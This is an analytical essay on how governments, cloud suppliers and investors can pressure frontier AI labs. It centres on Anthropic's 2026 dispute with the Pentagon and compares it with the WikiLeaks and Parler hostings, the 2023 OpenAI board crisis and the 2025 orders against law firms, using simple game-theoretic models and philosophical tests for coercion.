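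Anthropic must pay Amazon, Google and Microsoft their minimums even if it doesn't use the computers. It can end these contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches them and fails to fix the problem. By contrast, many of Anthropic's own customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Anthropic acknowledged in its S-1 filing that "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

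This mismatch makes a customer boycott more dangerous. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17 billion would come to $68 billion over a year, while it expected to pay $69.8 billion toward its commitments in the 12 months after September. If a boycott cut its revenue by a fifth, Anthropic would lose $13.6 billion a year, but its minimum payments would stay the same. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, so it could cover such a loss for some years. But it would have trouble growing as fast as its later commitments require.

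Anthropic also depends heavily on short-term compute, which costs significantly more than capacity under its multi-year contracts. It spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter, about half of its spending on compute and infrastructure, and cited this as a main reason for its $567 million operating loss.

Anthropic's most exposed contracts are probably the ones with SpaceX. They have grown to about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, and either side can end them on 90 days' notice once initial periods expire in January and March 2027. SpaceX could therefore take back all this capacity by about the end of May 2027. Anthropic expects to pay for nearly all of the $213.8 billion in conditional or terminable capacity after September 2027, so much of the capacity that could replace SpaceX's might not be ready in time. SpaceX could have its own reasons to give notice, as a rival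 lab, or face pressure to do so, as a military contractor. But it would also lose a lot of revenue. One customer, which Bloomberg reported was Anthropic, provided 34.5 percent of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue.

Anthropic's prospectus warned that government attitudes might hurt its ties with customers, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026). Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) lists the Pentagon and Dario Amodei's reputation among the other risks. The November amendment added the risk that debt-financed suppliers might deliver capacity late or not at all. These warnings are weak evidence of how likely the risks are, because companies list every serious risk they can think of to protect themselves from lawsuits. But they confirm that Anthropic's lawyers considered government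 hostility a material risk months after the court had blocked the February 27 order.

### WikiLeaks and Parler

Amazon has twice removed a controversial customer from its cloud within about a day. In late November 2010, WikiLeaks began publishing secret American diplomatic cables and moved its site to Amazon's servers. On November 30, staff of Senator Joe Lieberman, chair of the Senate's homeland security committee, called Amazon to ask about the hosting. Amazon removed the site the next day.

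Nobody is known to have threatened Amazon explicitly, and Lieberman had no power to order the removal. Amazon denied that a government inquiry was the reason. It said WikiLeaks had broken its terms of service by publishing material that it didn't own and that could endanger people. The timing suggests the call mattered, but Amazon might have removed the site anyway once it noticed what it was hosting.

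WikiLeaks soon found other hosts in Europe. It had more trouble replacing Visa, Mastercard and PayPal, which all cut it off within about a week. WikiLeaks later claimed that losing them had cost it 95 percent of its revenue.

Parler was a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump. On January 9, 2021, three days after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon told Parler that it would suspend its hosting the following night. Amazon had reported 98 posts to Parler that it said encouraged violence, and didn't believe Parler could moderate its users. Some politicians had called on technology companies to act, but there is no public evidence that an official threatened Amazon. Amazon seems to have acted mainly for its own reasons, which probably included its reputation and anger among its staff.

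Parler sued and argued that the contract gave it 30 days to fix any breach. Amazon pointed to other clauses that let it suspend a customer immediately, and on January 21 a federal judge refused to order Amazon to restore the service. Parler was offline for about five weeks before it found another host.

Both customers were tiny compared with Anthropic, so Amazon gave up very little revenue by dropping them. They needed only ordinary servers, which many companies rent out. A lab would have much more trouble moving, but Amazon would also lose far more by dropping it. The cases are more useful as a warning about contracts, because a broad usage policy gives a provider under pressure a lawful reason to act. An official who wants a provider to drop a lab might look for a breach that the provider could cite.

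### The fight over OpenAI's leadership

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board fired the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The board belonged to a nonprofit that controlled the company, so investors had no vote. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no board seat, and it learned of the decision only shortly before the public did.

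Late on Sunday, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would lead a new AI team there. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to join them unless the board resigned, and Microsoft said it had jobs for all of them. By late Tuesday the board had agreed to bring Altman back. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

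No government was involved, and Microsoft didn't need to threaten OpenAI's access to computing. It had the computers and a license to much of OpenAI's technology, so the staff could have continued their work at Microsoft, leaving the board with a nearly empty company.

The staff probably mattered more than Microsoft. Many were loyal to Altman, and they stood to make money from a planned share sale that the crisis had put in doubt. Other companies would gladly have hired them, but few could have hired almost all of them at once and given them enough chips. Microsoft's offer therefore made their threat to leave much easier to believe.

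It isn't clear that the board was defending a particular safety commitment, but its power to fire the chief executive was meant to be one, since OpenAI had set up the nonprofit to put its mission ahead of profit. The board could still legally have refused on Tuesday night, but doing so would probably have destroyed the company.

OpenAI now has more suppliers, and since October 2025 it has not had to give Microsoft the first chance to provide new computing capacity. Having more suppliers protects OpenAI better against a cutoff than against a repeat of 2023, when Microsoft offered to hire its staff. A large company with spare chips could still make such an offer.

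### Investors in the Pentagon dispute

Investors had less success in March 2026. On March 4, Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026) reported that investors were urging Anthropic to calm the dispute. The venture capital firms Lightspeed and Iconiq were in touch with Anthropic's executives and were discussing possible solutions with other investors. Some investors were frustrated that Amodei had antagonized Pentagon officials. One person briefed on the matter called it "an ego and diplomacy problem".

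No investor is known to have threatened to sell shares, withhold money or replace Amodei. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Reopens Talks with Pentagon After AI Safety Feud* (2026) reported that Amodei had resumed talks with the Pentagon by March 5. Investors may not have been the reason, because both sides already wanted a deal. Anthropic still had both of its limits in place when it sued on March 9.

The government's February 27 order put the value of the investors' shares at risk. To protect that value, investors put pressure on Anthropic to settle, without the government needing to threaten them directly. Some also asked their contacts in the administration to ease the dispute.

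Amazon was more cautious. When Anthropic came up at a meeting between Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and Hegseth, Jassy declined to take the lab's side, according to *Anthropic's investors don't have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* (Albergotti, 2026). An industry group that includes Amazon and Nvidia did send Hegseth a letter of concern, but it didn't name Anthropic. Objecting this way was safer because the Pentagon would have had to punish a whole industry to retaliate. One investor told Albergotti that Anthropic had asked it to say nothing, so silence isn't always a sign of disloyalty.

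The investors also disagreed among themselves. *Anthropic's investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff* (Mathews, 2026) draws on interviews with six people who had invested in the company. One said he "did not agree" with its position, while another thought Amodei had done the right thing even if it cost money. Some of the investors who spoke to Reuters thought Amodei would alienate employees and customers who admired his stance if he were seen to give in. An investor who wanted a concession therefore risked driving away the people who made the investment valuable, whereas at OpenAI in 2023 the staff and the biggest investor wanted the same outcome.

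### What holds these companies back

If Amazon dropped Anthropic, it would lose minimum payments that average about $11 billion a year. The Pentagon cloud contract that Amazon shares with other companies is capped at $9 billion in total. By the supplier's calculation described earlier, the threat of losing that contract would not be enough to make Amazon drop Anthropic. But the government has other ways to pressure Amazon and Google. Federal agencies have brought antitrust cases against both, and officials could offer to settle those cases or threaten to pursue them harder.

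Like Nvidia, cloud companies are less restrained by lost revenue when chips are scarce. But Amazon would find it harder than most to replace Anthropic, the largest user of its Trainium chips, because customers whose software runs on Nvidia's chips would have to adapt it for Trainium. Google would also damage its own investment in Anthropic, a stake that was worth close to $200 billion at the price of Anthropic's public offering.

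A contract restrains a provider only if it makes service hard to suspend. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic has blacked out large parts of the commercial agreements it published. Outsiders therefore can't easily judge what its suppliers could do if the government objected to them serving Anthropic.

Amazon and Google own minority stakes in Anthropic, and the shares they bought in 2026 carry no votes. Each investor can waive its own ownership cap, so the caps protect Anthropic less than they seem to. Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders will largely run Anthropic through a special class of shares for as long as enough of them stay. An outside investor therefore can't vote to remove a safety commitment.

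An investor might still be able to delay funding. According to Zinner, Google has promised Anthropic up to $20 billion in further financing and can postpone part of it if Anthropic misses revenue targets. Rijo says Google can tie $30 billion to such targets. Amazon will provide its additional $15 billion in stages as Anthropic meets milestones for computing capacity. A safety commitment that reduced Anthropic's sales enough could therefore also reduce its financing, even if nobody at Google objected to the commitment. This danger is small for now. Anthropic says it has historically exceeded the targets, and it has far more cash than either company is offering.

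### Pressure from the stock market

Anthropic priced its initial public offering at $83 a share on November 18 (Anthropic, 2026). The offering raised roughly $79.4 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026). The money makes Anthropic less dependent on any one backer. However, seven strategic partners, including Google and Nvidia, agreed to buy another $26 billion of non-voting stock, so its suppliers are still among its main sources of capital.

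Anthropic's listing has so far done little to spread ownership. The lab and some existing shareholders sold 980 million shares, about 5 percent of the company. They set aside up to a fifth of these for ordinary investors, according to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026). Ownership will spread further as employees and early backers sell. A government would find it harder to pressure thousands of small shareholders than a few venture capital firms, but small shareholders are less likely to lobby officials on the lab's behalf.

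Public investors will expect steady revenue, and they can react to news within minutes. A hostile post by a cabinet secretary could cut Anthropic's market value by billions of dollars before any customer left. The founders could ignore a fall in the share price for a while, since shareholders can't easily replace them. But Anthropic pays its staff partly in shares, so a long slump would make them harder to keep, and the 2023 fight at OpenAI showed how much power staff can have. However, a listed company must tell investors about serious risks to its business, which should make it harder for officials to threaten a lab in secret.

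Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might value the stock less because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' interests against its mission. Investors who bought anyway knew about that duty and the dispute with the Pentagon, so they have less reason to feel misled if a safety commitment costs them money. They may become less patient if it costs them much more than they expected.

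## Why some targets give in and others resist

Anthropic refused the "all lawful uses" term, while its rivals xAI and OpenAI made deals with the Pentagon. All three labs faced the same government, so the government's power alone can't explain why they chose differently.

### Three losses to compare

As in the earlier examples, a target should yield when

pR > Y,

where p is the chance that the coercer carries out its threat, R is what the target would then lose, and Y is what it would lose by yielding.

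Punishing the target would also hurt the coercer, which might, for example, have to replace a supplier. Call what the coercer would lose by ending the relationship C, the target's counter-leverage. Punishment also brings the coercer a benefit B, such as making other targets more obedient, and it should carry out the threat only if B is greater than C. Counter-leverage therefore protects a target by making the threat less believable, which lowers p.

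The coercer can also adjust its demand. If pR is 6, the target should accept any settlement in which it loses less than 6, so the coercer might ask for 5. A government with a weak legal case can therefore collect small concessions from many targets.

### The 2025 orders against law firms

President Trump's 2025 orders against law firms are a useful comparison because they also worked through clients' government contracts. The orders required contractors to disclose whether they had hired a targeted firm, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court allows DOJ to proceed with appeal over law firm executive orders*. The government could then reconsider those contracts.

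Perkins Coie, which had represented Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign, received an order on March 6, 2025, and sued five days later. The next day Judge Beryl Howell blocked the parts on contracting, hiring and access to government buildings, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Perkins Coie LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice*. Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey also received orders and sued, and all four firms won in district court. When the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia decided *Susman Godfrey LLP v. Executive Office of the President* (2025), every court that had considered such an order had permanently blocked all of it.

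Paul Weiss received an order on March 14 and settled on March 20, eight days after Howell's first ruling for Perkins Coie. It promised $40 million of free legal work, about 1.5 percent of a year's revenue, for causes the administration also supported. Eight more firms settled over the next few weeks without waiting for an order, and together promised another $900 million. *Will the Big Cowering Law Firms Now Stand Up to Trump* (Michaels 2026) lists all nine, including Willkie Farr & Gallagher, which later warned contractors that the February 27 order might be enforced informally.

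Whether a law firm settled probably depended more on the kind of work it did than on how much it relied on government contractors. Jenner & Block got more than 40 percent of its revenue from clients with government contracts or subcontracts, or their affiliates, and it still sued. Most of the firms that settled earned a lot of their money from mergers and other corporate deals, which often need federal approval. Paul Weiss's chairman, Brad Karp, told his staff that even a win in court wouldn't have solved the problem, because clients would still have seen the firm as out of favor with the administration.

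Here is a hypothetical example. Suppose two firms each earn 100 a year, and settling would cost either of them 6. The first specializes in lawsuits. If it refuses to settle, it loses 3 if a judge quickly blocks the order and 25 otherwise. With q as the chance of a quick ruling, it should fight when

3q + 25(1 − q) < 6, or q > 86 percent.

The second firm specializes in mergers and would lose 10 even if the court ruled quickly, because nervous clients would leave. It should settle no matter how good its legal case is.

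The firms that sued lost business. When the government disputed that its order had driven clients away from WilmerHale, Judge Richard Leon called the argument "absurd" (Axios, *Judge calls Trump's targeting of law firm "unconstitutional"*, 2025). But a year later, Rozenshtein and Wittes (*The Situation*, 2026) thought the firms seemed to be doing okay and that none had obviously lost most of its clients.

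Settling also had drawbacks. Several prominent litigators left Paul Weiss after it settled, and Microsoft replaced Simpson Thacher, which had also settled, with Jenner & Block in one lawsuit. Techdirt's *To Dodge A Fight With Trump, Law Firms Cut Deals* (2026) reports the legal commentator David Lat's view that things hadn't turned out so badly for the firms that settled, but adds that the deals had begun to cause new disputes with Trump. Neither settling nor fighting seems to have ruined a firm so far.

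The government moved to drop its appeal on March 2, 2026, and changed its mind the next day. After the D.C. Circuit heard arguments in May, one lawyer thought the government's best hope was to revive the part of the orders that revoked security clearances, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders*.

How often the pressure worked depends on which firms you count. Of the five firms that received full executive orders, only one (20 percent) settled. Adding the eight that settled in advance raises the figure to 9 of 13, or 69 percent. About a dozen other large firms received letters from a federal agency questioning their diversity programs, and neither settled nor sued. Counting them as targets lowers the figure to about 36 percent. Most of the firms that gave in did so before receiving an order, so a study of the orders alone would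 miss them, which is Drezner's point about hidden threats.

### What the Pentagon stood to lose

The law firms had almost no leverage over the government, which would lose little if Perkins Coie shrank. Anthropic had considerable leverage because Claude was the only AI model on the Pentagon's classified networks. Duffy writes in *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* that hours after the February 27 order, the United States and Israel began bombing Iran with the help of Anthropic's tools.

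The Pentagon knew that Claude would be hard to replace. More than a week before the deadline, a senior defense official told Axios that disentangling it would be "an enormous pain in the ass" and that Anthropic would "pay a price" for forcing the Pentagon to do it. In the simple model, such difficulty should make the coercer hesitate, but it seems to have made the official angrier, perhaps because it showed how dependent the military had become.

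Hegseth also reduced the Pentagon's own loss by exempting it from the ban for up to six months, but contractors got less relief. In some cases they would need at least six months to replace Claude, according to *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), a court filing by TechNet and three other technology trade associations. Claude had written code throughout their products, and they often couldn't tell which parts. The Pentagon gave contractors 180 days to certify that they had removed Claude, but the associations' members found officials asking them to start complying within days or weeks. The order therefore burdened the official who issued it less than it burdened the military and its suppliers as a whole.

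A supplier of a critical product may have counter-leverage that it can't responsibly use. Anthropic never threatened to use its own, and Dario Amodei had repeatedly promised to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, so officials had little reason to fear a sudden cutoff. Trump still threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help during the transition. Amodei's promise weakened Anthropic's bargaining position, but withdrawing Claude during a war could have endangered troops and would have confirmed the Pentagon's claim that the company wanted a veto over military operations.

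Emil Michael's "very close" email of March 4 showed that the Pentagon still wanted a deal after punishing Anthropic. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (N.D. Cal. 2026), Judge Rita Lin thought the government might well have quietly made a deal once it had punished the company in public. If so, officials may have seen the designation as something they could trade away later, which would have made it easier to impose.

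Anthropic's position improved in April, when it announced the first version of Mythos after briefing senior officials at several agencies. On April 17, Amodei had what Anthropic called "productive and constructive" talks at the White House about working together on the model. Lin cites news reports from around that time that the NSA and NASA had begun using it and that the White House budget office was preparing to let other agencies do the same. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which had labeled Anthropic a risk.

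But the government's interest in Mythos didn't get the designation lifted. Hegseth rejected Anthropic's appeal on June 3, and nine days later the Commerce Department restricted a newer version of the same model. A more capable model gives officials more reason to work with a lab, but also to want control over it.

### What rivals' willingness changes

At the February 24 meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. A willing rival reduces the target's counter-leverage because the coercer can replace the target more easily. Having other labs to intimidate can also make punishment more attractive. Suppose the Pentagon loses 5 units of value by replacing Claude, but gains 2 from each of three other labs that become more accommodating after Anthropic is punished. The Pentagon then comes out ahead by 1. Rozenshtein and Wittes think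 that intimidating the other labs was one purpose of the order.

xAI quickly agreed to supply its model, Grok, without restrictions. The day after Hegseth announced the designation, OpenAI announced its own deal for classified work, with limits that sounded much like Anthropic's. Its technology was not to be used for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI claimed that it had secured all the safety terms Anthropic wanted, plus additional guardrails.

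Rozenshtein and Wittes concluded that the contract wording OpenAI had published by March 2 added little. The limit on autonomous weapons applied only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", and Hegseth can rewrite the department's policy. The limit on surveillance covered only "unconstrained monitoring" of "private information", so the contract might allow somewhat constrained monitoring, or monitoring of information the government considers public. These terms seem close to the offer Anthropic had refused two days earlier.

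OpenAI's approach has some merit. When a contract repeats a legal duty, breaking the law also breaches the contract, so the company can act without waiting for a prosecutor or a court. Duffy adds that OpenAI negotiated structural limits on how the military could use its technology, which she considers significant. A technical barrier can work even when the two sides disagree about what the contract means.

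If the Pentagon broke the terms, however, OpenAI's remedy would be to end the contract, which the company said it could do but didn't expect to need to. Duffy points out that Anthropic also thought it was free to leave. OpenAI's position might be somewhat stronger, because excluding Anthropic left the Pentagon with one fewer alternative. But OpenAI would still have to risk a similar punishment to enforce its limits.

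A simple game shows how one lab's willingness to yield puts pressure on another. Two labs receive the same demand to drop a safety commitment, and each must hold or yield without knowing what the other will do. The payoffs are made up, and Lab A's comes first in each cell.

| Two-lab game | Lab B holds | Lab B yields |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A holds | 0, 0 | −4, +3 |
| Lab A yields | +3, −4 | −1, −1 |

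Two labs deciding whether to yield can face a prisoner's dilemma. If only one yields, it wins the other's government business, while the lab that holds loses customers and may be punished. If both yield, neither gains an advantage and both lose the commitment. If Lab B holds, Lab A gets a payoff of 3 by yielding and 0 by holding. If Lab B yields, Lab A gets −1 by yielding and −4 by holding. Lab A does better by yielding in either case, and so does Lab B, so both yield and get −1, although both would have preferred to hold and get 0.

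The result can change if the labs expect many such demands. Suppose each lab holds until the other yields, and then yields from that point on. A lab that breaks ranks gains 3 now and loses 1 in every later round. If it values each round at a fraction δ of the one before, it should hold when

δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 3, or δ ≥ 75 percent.

A lab that is short of cash, or expects a friendlier administration soon, may put less weight on the future consequences of giving in. Labs could also promise each other to resist, though antitrust law limits such agreements.

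A lab may also care about the commitment itself. Anthropic told the Pentagon that dropping its limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". If yielding lowers Lab A's payoff by 4 for this reason, it gets −1 instead of 3 by yielding alone, and −5 instead of −1 when both yield. Lab A should now hold whatever Lab B does, and Lab B, whose payoffs are unchanged, should still yield, which is roughly what happened in February 2026.

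The game fits the law firms too. Karp complained that when Paul Weiss was in trouble, rival firms had tried to take its clients and lawyers. But Rozenshtein and Wittes note that there are many more law firms than frontier labs, so if some firms give in, others are still left to fight.

The payoffs in the game are the labs' own, so they don't show whether the public would be better off if both labs held out. If the government's demand is reasonable, its ability to turn to another lab is ordinary competition between suppliers. The Pentagon would get worse terms if all its vendors insisted on the same restriction, whether or not the restriction was sensible.

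There is little evidence about labs. Four labs received the Pentagon's demand, and one is known to have refused outright. Anthropic differed from the others in its founders, its customers and its place on the classified networks, and four cases are too few to tell which difference mattered. These cases are also known only because the dispute became public. The law firms are a larger group, but this comparison includes them because the orders against them resembled the one against Anthropic, so they aren't a random sample of companies the government has pressured.

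### Support for Anthropic and chilled speech

Some of Anthropic's supporters worked for companies that stood to gain from its troubles. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists a brief supporting Anthropic from employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities. The OpenAI employees were opposing a measure that had just helped their company win a contract. Retired senior military officers, 149 former judges, and a group of Catholic theologians and ethicists also filed briefs on Anthropic's side.

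Employees can change a lab's payoffs if they are willing to leave. In the example above, a lab that expected to lose more than 3 in staff and reputation by yielding would have no reason to yield. Signing a brief is a much weaker step than resigning, so it isn't clear that OpenAI's payoff changed much.

The large companies were quieter. In early March Duffy criticized Boeing, Lockheed Martin, Palantir, Amazon and Google for saying almost nothing in public. The four trade associations then supported Anthropic in court, arguing that a contract dispute did not justify a supply chain risk designation.

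In the California case, 38 people working at major AI companies warned that the measures would discourage professional debate about AI's risks. The trade associations' members feared similar treatment. These were predictions by people who wanted Anthropic to win, and nobody has measured whether people wrote less or raised fewer objections as a result.

The law firms provide somewhat better evidence, because lawyers' work leaves a public record. Small firms have taken on an outsize share of cases against the administration because they fear retribution less than some large firms do, according to Law360's *Boutique Firms Emerge As Trump Admin's 'Achilles' Heel'*. This suggests that the orders influenced even firms that never received one. Small firms can take some of the cases that large firms avoid, but a small company can't easily replace a frontier lab that has stopped speaking out.

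### Costs to the government

The order hurt the government partly by burdening its suppliers. Contractors spent time and money searching their products for Claude and rebuilding them, and many found no workable substitute for some tasks. TechNet and the other associations warned that technology companies would reconsider whether government work was worth the risk, but the associations had an interest in saying so and didn't name a company that had left. If some do leave, the Pentagon will have fewer bidders and probably pay higher prices, though this could take years to show up.

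The Commerce Department's letter in June gave foreign customers a stronger reason to look for other suppliers. Woodward and Rogoyski report that government users in allied countries lost access to Anthropic's two best models without warning and had no contractual remedy. They argue that allies should treat access to American models as something Washington can withdraw. It is unclear whether any allied government has replaced an American lab as a result.

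Duffy worries that the Pentagon's order made American models riskier for contractors than Chinese ones, since no Chinese AI company had received the same label. But downloads are poor evidence that the order drove customers away, because Chinese models with downloadable weights had already overtaken American ones on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, when she wrote just days after the order.

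## Telling coercion from regulation and from a buyer's choice

If coercion is any threat of harm meant to change a lab's choice, then a customer who threatens to leave is coercing the lab, and so is a legislature that attaches a fine to a safety law. That definition works for identifying who has power over a lab, but it is too broad for deciding whether someone has misused that power.

### What a lab is entitled to

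Most modern work on coercion starts from a 1969 essay by the philosopher Robert Nozick. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* explains that in accounts like his, threats coerce people and offers generally don't. A threat differs from an offer in that it would leave its target worse off than some baseline. A robber who says "your money or your life" is making a threat, because people who keep their money normally stay alive. A travel agent who withholds a vacation until you pay is making an offer, because vacations aren't normally free.

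The right baseline isn't always clear. Nozick imagined an owner who beats his slave every day, but one day promises to skip the beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with an ordinary day, but a threat compared with how the owner ought to behave. Nozick chose whichever baseline the slave would prefer. That rule works badly for a lab with a government contract, because the lab would prefer the baseline in which the government keeps paying.

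Alan Wertheimer proposed a two-part test in his 1987 book *Coercion*. A proposal is coercive if it would leave the target worse off than it ought to be, usually by violating its rights, and if the target has no reasonable choice but to give in. *Coercion and coercive offers* (2026), a teaching handout, gives Wertheimer's example of someone who will rescue a drowning man only for $10,000. The drowning man is better off with this proposal than without it, but the proposal is a threat if the rescuer had a duty to save him for free.

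The Pentagon owed Anthropic payment for the work it had done but not another contract, so a threat not to renew was hard bargaining. But the February 27 order threatened sales of Claude that Anthropic was entitled to make without the Pentagon's permission, such as to a hospital or to the billing department of a tank maker.

Whether the Pentagon coerced Anthropic also depends on whether coercion has to succeed. Nozick thinks it does, so on his view the Pentagon at most attempted to coerce Anthropic, which refused. Kiener, in *Coercion*, notes that other philosophers focus on what the coercer does, whatever the outcome. Their view seems better for judging officials, because a lab with plenty of cash might resist a threat that would make a poorer one give in, even though the official acted the same way in both cases.

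Some philosophers think coercion doesn't have to be wrongful. A police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" seems to be coercing someone, even if the threat is justified. This is partly a dispute about a word, and we can call the justified cases "pressure" instead. A more serious drawback of defining coercion by what a lab is entitled to is that people who disagree about labs' rights will also disagree about which threats are coercive.

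### Would the government have done it anyway?

A test from contract law avoids some of that disagreement. In *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings*, Elhauge (2016) treats a threat to take an otherwise legal action as coercive only if it is "contrived", meaning that the person making it would not have taken the action if they had been unable to threaten it. Otherwise it is a warning, which helps both sides because it lets them agree on something better.

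Suppose Claude without limits is worth 10 to the Pentagon and a rival model is worth 6. If Claude with Anthropic's limits is worth 5, the Pentagon would switch to the rival anyway, and warning Anthropic beforehand helps the company. If Claude with limits is worth 8, the Pentagon would keep Claude if it couldn't make threats, so a threat to cancel is contrived.

The evidence is mixed on whether the Pentagon's threat to cancel Anthropic's contract was contrived. Pete Hegseth had ordered officials to put the "all lawful uses" term in every AI contract, which suggests that the Pentagon would have dropped any vendor that refused. But the Pentagon had used Claude under the same limits since 2024 without calling those limits a security risk. Even if the threat was contrived, it was mild, because the contract was a tiny part of Anthropic's revenue.

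The wider ban is easier to identify as coercion. The Pentagon gains almost nothing by stopping a caterer from using Claude to plan menus, except leverage over Anthropic and a way to warn other labs. It's hard to imagine officials imposing such a ban if they couldn't use it as a threat. Elhauge points out that such a contrived threat can still be credible, because making it stirs up emotions and puts the threatener's reputation at stake. Once Hegseth had given Anthropic a deadline, he would have looked weak if he had let it pass without acting.

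### Five tests

For practical purposes, five questions separate coercion from regulation and from a buyer's choice fairly well.

One test is whether the official has legal authority for the threatened action. If the action is itself illegal, the threat is wrong regardless of which theory of coercion one accepts. But legal authority isn't enough to make a threat legitimate, since a legislature can pass a vindictive law.

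One test is whether the same rule applies to everyone in the same position. The Constitution forbids bills of attainder, laws that punish a particular person without a trial. Just Security's *The War on Anthropic* argues that the measures against Anthropic singled it out for punishment, and that the president can't do alone what the Constitution forbids even Congress to do. Judge Rita Lin decided the case over those measures on other grounds. But naming one company isn't always punishment. In 2018 the D.C. Circuit upheld a law that banned the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky from federal systems, because the law was meant to protect those systems.

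One test is whether the penalty is linked to the purpose of the power behind it. Kiener gives the example of someone who threatens to report a person's crimes unless that person joins a medical trial. Reporting crimes is fine, but it has nothing to do with medical trials. American law has a similar rule for building permits. In 1987 the Supreme Court struck down a condition that would have made a California couple let the public cross their beach in return for permission to build a bigger house. The state had said it was worried about the view from the road, but the crossing would not have protected that view. Clodfelter and Sullivan's *Substantive Due Process Through the Just Compensation Clause* describes the two resulting requirements, an "essential nexus" between the condition and the harm and a "rough proportionality" in size. Courts haven't extended these rules to AI models, but the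 rules are a sensible guide. If a model fails a test for cyberattacks, delaying that model is proportionate, but blocking everything else the lab sells isn't.

One test for coercion is whether the penalty reaches third parties who have no part in the dispute. Washington Examiner's *War Department's secondary boycott strategy against Anthropic could backfire* (2026) compares the order with labor law, which forbids unions from spreading a dispute with one employer through a whole supply chain. The article also notes that the Pentagon's contractors include the fast-food restaurants inside its building.

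One test for coercion is whether the lab can get an independent review before the damage is done. A court ruling six months later may come too late to bring customers back. In an emergency, officials may have to act first, but the review should then follow within days.

Some of these questions matter more than others. A buyer can single out one company without doing anything wrong, since every purchase involves choosing a seller, but a threat with no legal authority behind it is wrong even if it passes every other test.

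### Six cases

The table applies the tests to six cases. The two licenses are hypothetical.

| Case | Legal authority | General rule | Link to purpose | Third parties | Review | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agency stops buying from a lab | Yes | Not needed | Yes, if the product doesn't suit the agency | None | Limited | Buyer's choice |
| It bars the product from contractors' work for it | Yes, by contract or statute | Desirable | Yes, if there is evidence of a risk | Only in work for the agency | Needed if it labels the lab a risk | Usually a buyer's choice |
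| It bars contractors from all commerce with the lab | None | No | No | All their business with the lab | None beforehand | Coercion |
| A license to release a model depends on a safety test | Yes, if Congress creates it | Yes | Yes | Customers wait for the model | Appeal | Regulation |
| The same license depends on the chief executive's silence | No, under the First Amendment | No | No | Customers wait for the model | Appeal, if the lab can prove the motive | Coercion |
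| A cloud company drops a lab unprompted | Depends on the contract | Not needed | Not needed | The lab's customers | Suit for breach of contract | Private choice |

An agency can usually stop buying a product simply because it prefers another. The US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic but still called the Pentagon "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". The president's directive was different because it covered every agency. An agency that funds museums has no use for autonomous weapons, so Anthropic's refusal to allow them can't explain why that agency should stop using Claude.

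Banning the product from contractors' work is like asking a restaurant to leave peanuts out of a dish because of an allergy. A diner can ask for this even if the danger is small. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the designation under Section 3252 let contractors write military software with Claude, but the Pentagon could separately tell them not to. That seems reasonable if the Pentagon is paying for the software. Publicly calling the lab a security risk requires better evidence because it does more harm, since customers with no military work also hear it.

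The ban on all commerce is like the diner demanding that the restaurant never buy peanuts for anyone. Congress could give the Pentagon the power to impose such a ban by statute, as it did with certain Chinese telecommunications equipment, and the ban would then pass the test of legal authority. It would still fail the other tests unless ordinary office use of Claude posed some danger to the military.

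The safety license could cost a lab far more than a lost Pentagon contract. If a lab expected a model to earn $4 billion a year, a failed test that delayed it by three months would cost the lab $1 billion. The license is still regulation, because no company is entitled to sell a product that endangers the public. It would be less clearly regulation if officials kept the standard secret or let a favored lab skip the test. The 2026 framework is harder to classify than the license in the table because it is unpublished.

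Making the license depend on silence is coercive even if the government has no duty to offer licenses. Berman (2012), in *Coercion, Compulsion, and the ACA*, argues that the state can coerce people by putting conditions on a benefit it doesn't have to provide. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Mitchell Berman on Conditional Federal Grants and the Constitution* (2025) applies the point to federal grants, which nobody has a right to receive but which can't carry conditions that undermine constitutional rights. The philosopher David Zimmerman thought that an employer who offers miserable wages to someone stranded on an island is coercing that person if the employer has also prevented anyone from building boats. His example suggests another reason the license condition is coercive, since the lab needs a license because the government requires one.

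It would be acceptable for officials to ask a lab not to publish the attack methods used in the test, because that protects the test, but not to ask its chief executive to stop criticizing the defense secretary. Officials would rarely put such a demand in writing, so a lab would have to show that the government had licensed similar models from quieter companies.

When a cloud company drops a lab for its own reasons, the lab's rights depend mainly on their contract. If the contract lets either side leave on 90 days' notice, the company may do so. A threat to break the contract could be coercive even if no official was involved. Antitrust law might also apply if several cloud companies agreed to drop the lab together.

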